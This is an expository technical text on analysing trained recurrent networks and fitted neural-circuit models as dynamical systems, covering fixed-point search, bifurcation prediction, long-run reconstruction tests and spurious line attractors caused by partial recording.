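- An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby trajectories approach and then never leave. With g = 0.5, T = 0 is an attractor, because each step shrinks the room's deviation to 0.3 of its previous size.
- An eigenvalue of the Jacobian at a fixed point is the factor λ by which one step stretches or shrinks a small displacement in a particular direction. The house has only one direction, and λ = 0.8 − g.
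- A bifurcation is a qualitative change in long-run behaviour when a parameter passes a critical value. The house has one at g = 1.8, where λ = −1.

A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. At g = 2, λ is −1.2 and the thermostat overcorrects. A room one degree too warm is 1.2 degrees too cold after one step and 1.44 degrees too warm after two. A real heater has limits, so suppose w must stay between −1.5 and 1.5. The swings then stop growing, and the room ends up alternating between 0.83 degrees too warm and 0.83 degrees too cold. This cycle is an attractor too. The fixed point T = 0 still exists, but a simulation started almost anywhere else never settles there.

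A model trained only on a record made at g = 0.5 learns T(t+1) = 0.3 T(t) and forecasts perfectly. If we change the 0.3 to −1.2, we can correctly conclude that the altered law is unstable. But the model cannot predict what happens when someone removes the thermostat. The factor 0.3 could come from a room that keeps 0.8 of its deviation and a gain of 0.5, or from a draughtier room that keeps 0.5 and a gain of 0.2. Without the thermostat, the factor would be 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. We can therefore draw conclusions about the house from a changed eigenvalue only if we know which part of the house the change represents.

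### Finding fixed points in recurrent networks

A network with hundreds of units may have many fixed points, and running it forwards finds only the attractors. Running it backwards finds points that repel in every direction. Neither reveals a saddle, which attracts in some directions and repels in others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a search that finds all three. For a network whose state changes at the rate dx/dt = F(x), it works as follows:

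1. Run the network normally and pick many states along its trajectories.
2. From each one, search for a nearby minimum of q(x) = ½|F(x)|². This is half the squared speed of the state, and it is zero only at a fixed point.
3. Compute the Jacobian of F at each point found.
4. Read its eigenvalues. In continuous time, a displacement grows if the real part is positive and shrinks if it is negative. An imaginary part means that the state rotates.

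For a model that advances in steps, one replaces F(x) with f(x) − x, as *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) sets out.

The search may also stop at a slow point, where the state moves very slowly. Slow points often remain after a bifurcation. The equation dx/dt = x² + a has two fixed points when a is negative, at ±√(−a). They merge at a = 0 and vanish when a is positive, but if a is small, the state still moves slowly near x = 0.

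Sussillo and Barak applied the search to networks trained on tasks rather than on recordings. One network of 1,000 units had to remember three independent bits, each set to +1 or −1 by brief input pulses. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each possible memory. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check whether the network used the saddles, the researchers increased the strength of an input pulse in small increments. The trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle until it crossed to the other memory. This is stronger evidence than the map of fixed points alone because it links a saddle to the network's behavior.

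A second network produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. Each trajectory circled a fixed point at a large distance, and the imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues at that point closely matched the required frequency. A third network had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to store two numbers. It stored them on an approximate plane of slow points, along which the state barely drifts.

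The researchers then altered the third network's law by adding random noise to its recurrent weights. The plane stayed in roughly the same place, but the state drifted along it faster and the output became less accurate. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task generally have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points.

Other stored memories are easier to disrupt. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (October 2026) described networks built on the wiring of the fly's compass, the circuit that tracks the fly's heading. Of 40 networks, 36 learned to store a heading, and most did so on a ring of nearly fixed states. The eigenvalue along the ring was between 0.991 and 1.044. It has to be close to 1 because a factor of 0.99 erases 63% of a stored displacement in 100 steps, while a factor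 of 1.01 makes it 2.7 times as large. Changing all the weights uniformly moves the eigenvalue away from 1 and spoils the memory.

A fixed point may also result more from a network's design than from its training. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines an image classifier that repeatedly updates its state while processing an image. For each input, the state had a single attracting fixed point. But an untrained copy of the network also had only stable fixed points, so the stability of the trained network's fixed points is not evidence of what it learned.

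The same classifier illustrates a limit of eigenvalues. They were all smaller than 1 in size, yet some displacements grew before they shrank. A small example shows how this can happen:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + 4 x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t)

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but raising x₂ by one makes x₁ 4 higher after one step and still 4 higher after two, before it begins to return. Mathematicians call such a system non-normal. Its eigenvalues show that the disturbance will die out, but not how large it becomes first.

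*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) also objects that researchers choose subjectively the speed below which a point counts as slow, and that a linear approximation around one fixed point cannot cover a region that contains a second fixed point or a cycle. The paper recommends fitting a small nonlinear model to the network's main motions instead.

### Testing long-run behaviour

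The fixed points of a model trained on recordings are informative about the real system only if the model reproduces that system's long-run behaviour. Training models with this aim is called dynamical systems reconstruction. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ordinary forecast errors are a poor test of long-run behaviour, because even a perfect model's forecasts of a chaotic system soon fail.

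Researchers compare statistics of long runs, such as the distribution of states the system visits and the power spectrum, which measures how strongly the system fluctuates at each frequency. They can also compare the largest Lyapunov exponent and the fractal dimension of the attractor. The runs often need 10,000 steps or more, and researchers discard the beginning of each.

Durstewitz and colleagues ran such rollouts for models trained on weather, traffic, energy and brain recordings. Standard forecasting models ended in a flat line or a simple cycle, or diverged. A flat line means the model has a stable fixed point, which the recorded system may not have. Models trained for reconstruction kept fluctuating realistically, and on some datasets they also made better short forecasts. The group developed several of the reconstruction models itself, but that doesn't change the fact that a flat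 line is wrong for a system that keeps fluctuating.

Matching statistics are still not enough to establish the law. Take the chaotic map x → 4x(1−x) and its mirror image, x → 1 − 4x(1−x). One visits each part of the range as often as the other does, and they have the same power spectrum and Lyapunov exponent. But from x = 0.3 the first map goes to 0.84 and the second to 0.16, and a small nudge to x moves the next state in opposite directions in the two maps. Here a one-step forecast would expose the wrong law, so long-run tests should supplement short-run tests rather than replace them. *Data-Based Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) lists degeneracy, in which different models fit the data about equally well, among the field's often overlooked problems. As Falasca and Zanna's three emulators showed, a model can also pass both kinds of test and still become unstable after a small push.

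### Predicting behaviour outside the training range

Bifurcations matter in practice because a slowly changing parameter can carry a system across one. Durstewitz and colleagues give as examples rising greenhouse gases in the climate and the build-up of bacteria before blood poisoning. Noise can also knock a system from one attractor to another, so an abrupt change in a recording does not prove that the law has changed.

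To predict a bifurcation, a model has to represent how the law depends on the parameter. Researchers can train one model on recordings from several versions of a system. In the design that Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, analyse, version j has the weights

θ_j = θ_c + l_j θ_v

All versions share θ_c and θ_v, and the model learns a separate number l_j for each version. Given records of the house at gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it would learn the factors 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which lie on a straight line. Extending the line to g = 0 gives 0.8, the correct factor for a house without a thermostat. Extending it to g = 1.8 predicts the bifurcation, even though the room was stable in every record. Changing l in this model corresponds to a real change in the house, whereas changing the factor 0.3 in the earlier model did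 not.

In larger models, such extrapolation tends to fail. One reason is that a real parameter usually acts on only a few entries of the Jacobian. In the Lorenz system, the parameter for heating strength acts on only one entry. In a network, l can change every entry, and training does little to remove small spurious effects. These effects grow in proportion to the distance from the training range, until an eigenvalue crosses the stability limit and the model shows a bifurcation that the system lacks. Trede and colleagues therefore penalize the number and size of l's effects.

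Another problem is that a single number controls both where a fixed point lies and how stable it is. In the house these are separate, since a small heater left on all the time moves the fixed point without changing λ. Trede and colleagues use a method they call feature splitting, which gives the model two numbers, one for the weights that affect the Jacobian and one for those that only shift the state.

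A third difficulty comes from advancing in steps. Suppose a room without a thermostat loses heat at the rate k, so that its temperature deviation T follows dT/dt = −kT. Over one time unit, T shrinks by the factor e^(−k), which is 0.819 at k = 0.2 and 0.741 at k = 0.3. A straight line through these two values reaches −1.05 at k = 2.6, which predicts growing swings in a very draughty room. The true factor is 0.07, and the room just cools faster. Neither of the two remedies corrects this error, but Trede and colleagues derive a formula for how far a stepwise model can extrapolate before the error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

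The penalty was tested on the Lorenz system, using training data only from the range in which the system settles at one of two fixed points. Models with and without the penalty did about equally well in that range. Outside it, the models without the penalty failed at the onset of chaos, while those with it reproduced the true behaviour far into the chaotic range. Feature splitting was tested on the Selkov oscillator, a textbook model of a chemical reaction. Models with splitting predicted both the start of oscillations and the later return to a steady state, even though the reaction always settled down in their training data. Giving a model two unrestricted numbers did not have the same effect.

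These are clear successes at predicting behaviour absent from the data, but the test systems have the properties that the remedies assume. Their parameters enter the equations in a simple way and affect few entries of the Jacobian. Trede and colleagues acknowledge that other systems may differ. Durstewitz and colleagues note that predicting a new regime is intractable without any such assumptions.

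### Attractors that the circuit lacks

Neuroscientists often fit a network to recorded neural activity and then look for attractors in the fitted network. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. Activity can rest anywhere along the line, so a circuit can store a quantity, such as the running total of an input, as the activity's position on it. Researchers have proposed line attractors as the basis of decision-making, working memory and aggression.

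*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice on two simulated circuits that both kept a running total. One had a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity triggers the next and nothing feeds back. A feedforward chain has no slow direction, and all the eigenvalues of its connection matrix are zero. It retains an input only while the signal travels along it.

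The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well and appeared to contain a line attractor, but only one of the circuits had one. In each model, the slowest time constant was more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. Earlier studies had taken a ratio above 2 as a sign of an approximate line attractor.

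A simple chain shows how the error arises. Let 100 neurons pass random inputs along, one neuron per step, while an output neuron y adds up the activity of all 100. Only y is recorded. Each new value of y is the sum of 100 independent inputs, and 99 of them were already in the previous value. The best linear prediction from y alone is therefore

y(t+1) = 0.99 y(t)

This looks like a slow, self-sustaining memory, although y has no effect on its own future. The memory is in the unrecorded neurons. A model with few variables cannot contain a long chain, so it can reproduce slow activity only with an eigenvalue close to 1.

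The two explanations predict different responses to a perturbation. If an experimenter briefly pushes up y alone, the extra activity disappears at the next step in the chain, while in the fitted model 37% of it remains after 100 steps. The push must be precise, because if it also excites the first neuron in the chain, y stays high for 100 steps and the chain could easily be mistaken for a line attractor. In a real circuit, the corresponding test is to push the recorded activity along the supposed line and see whether it stays at its new position. Vinograd and colleagues have since begun using perturbations to test a proposed line attractor in the hypothalamus.

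Qian and colleagues found that a true line attractor usually survives partial recording, so the main danger is false positives. In nonlinear circuits, partial recording could also produce false cycles and extra stable fixed points. Consistent with this, *JEDI* (2026) fitted its method to the activity of a network trained on a memory task and recovered the approximate ring of fixed points that the network was known to have. This result shows that the method can find a real structure, but not that it would avoid producing a false one.

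Recording more neurons helps. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that with extremely sparse recordings, the reconstructed dynamics can differ widely from the true dynamics, even in an idealized case where the circuit's equations are known. A wiring diagram can also rule out false feedback. In the simulated zebrafish that Lueckmann and colleagues studied, the model without wiring information produced false oscillations after a strong perturbation.

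The most direct remedy is to include perturbations in the training data, as Tolle and colleagues did. But electrical stimulation can saturate the signal at the electrodes that deliver it, so they had to mask the channels at the active stimulation sites in their human recordings. They extended their identifiability proof to recordings with such gaps, provided that the data for every set of masked channels also include steps without stimulation. The gaps are a serious handicap when testing for a line attractor, because the test depends on seeing whether the stimulated activity persists.
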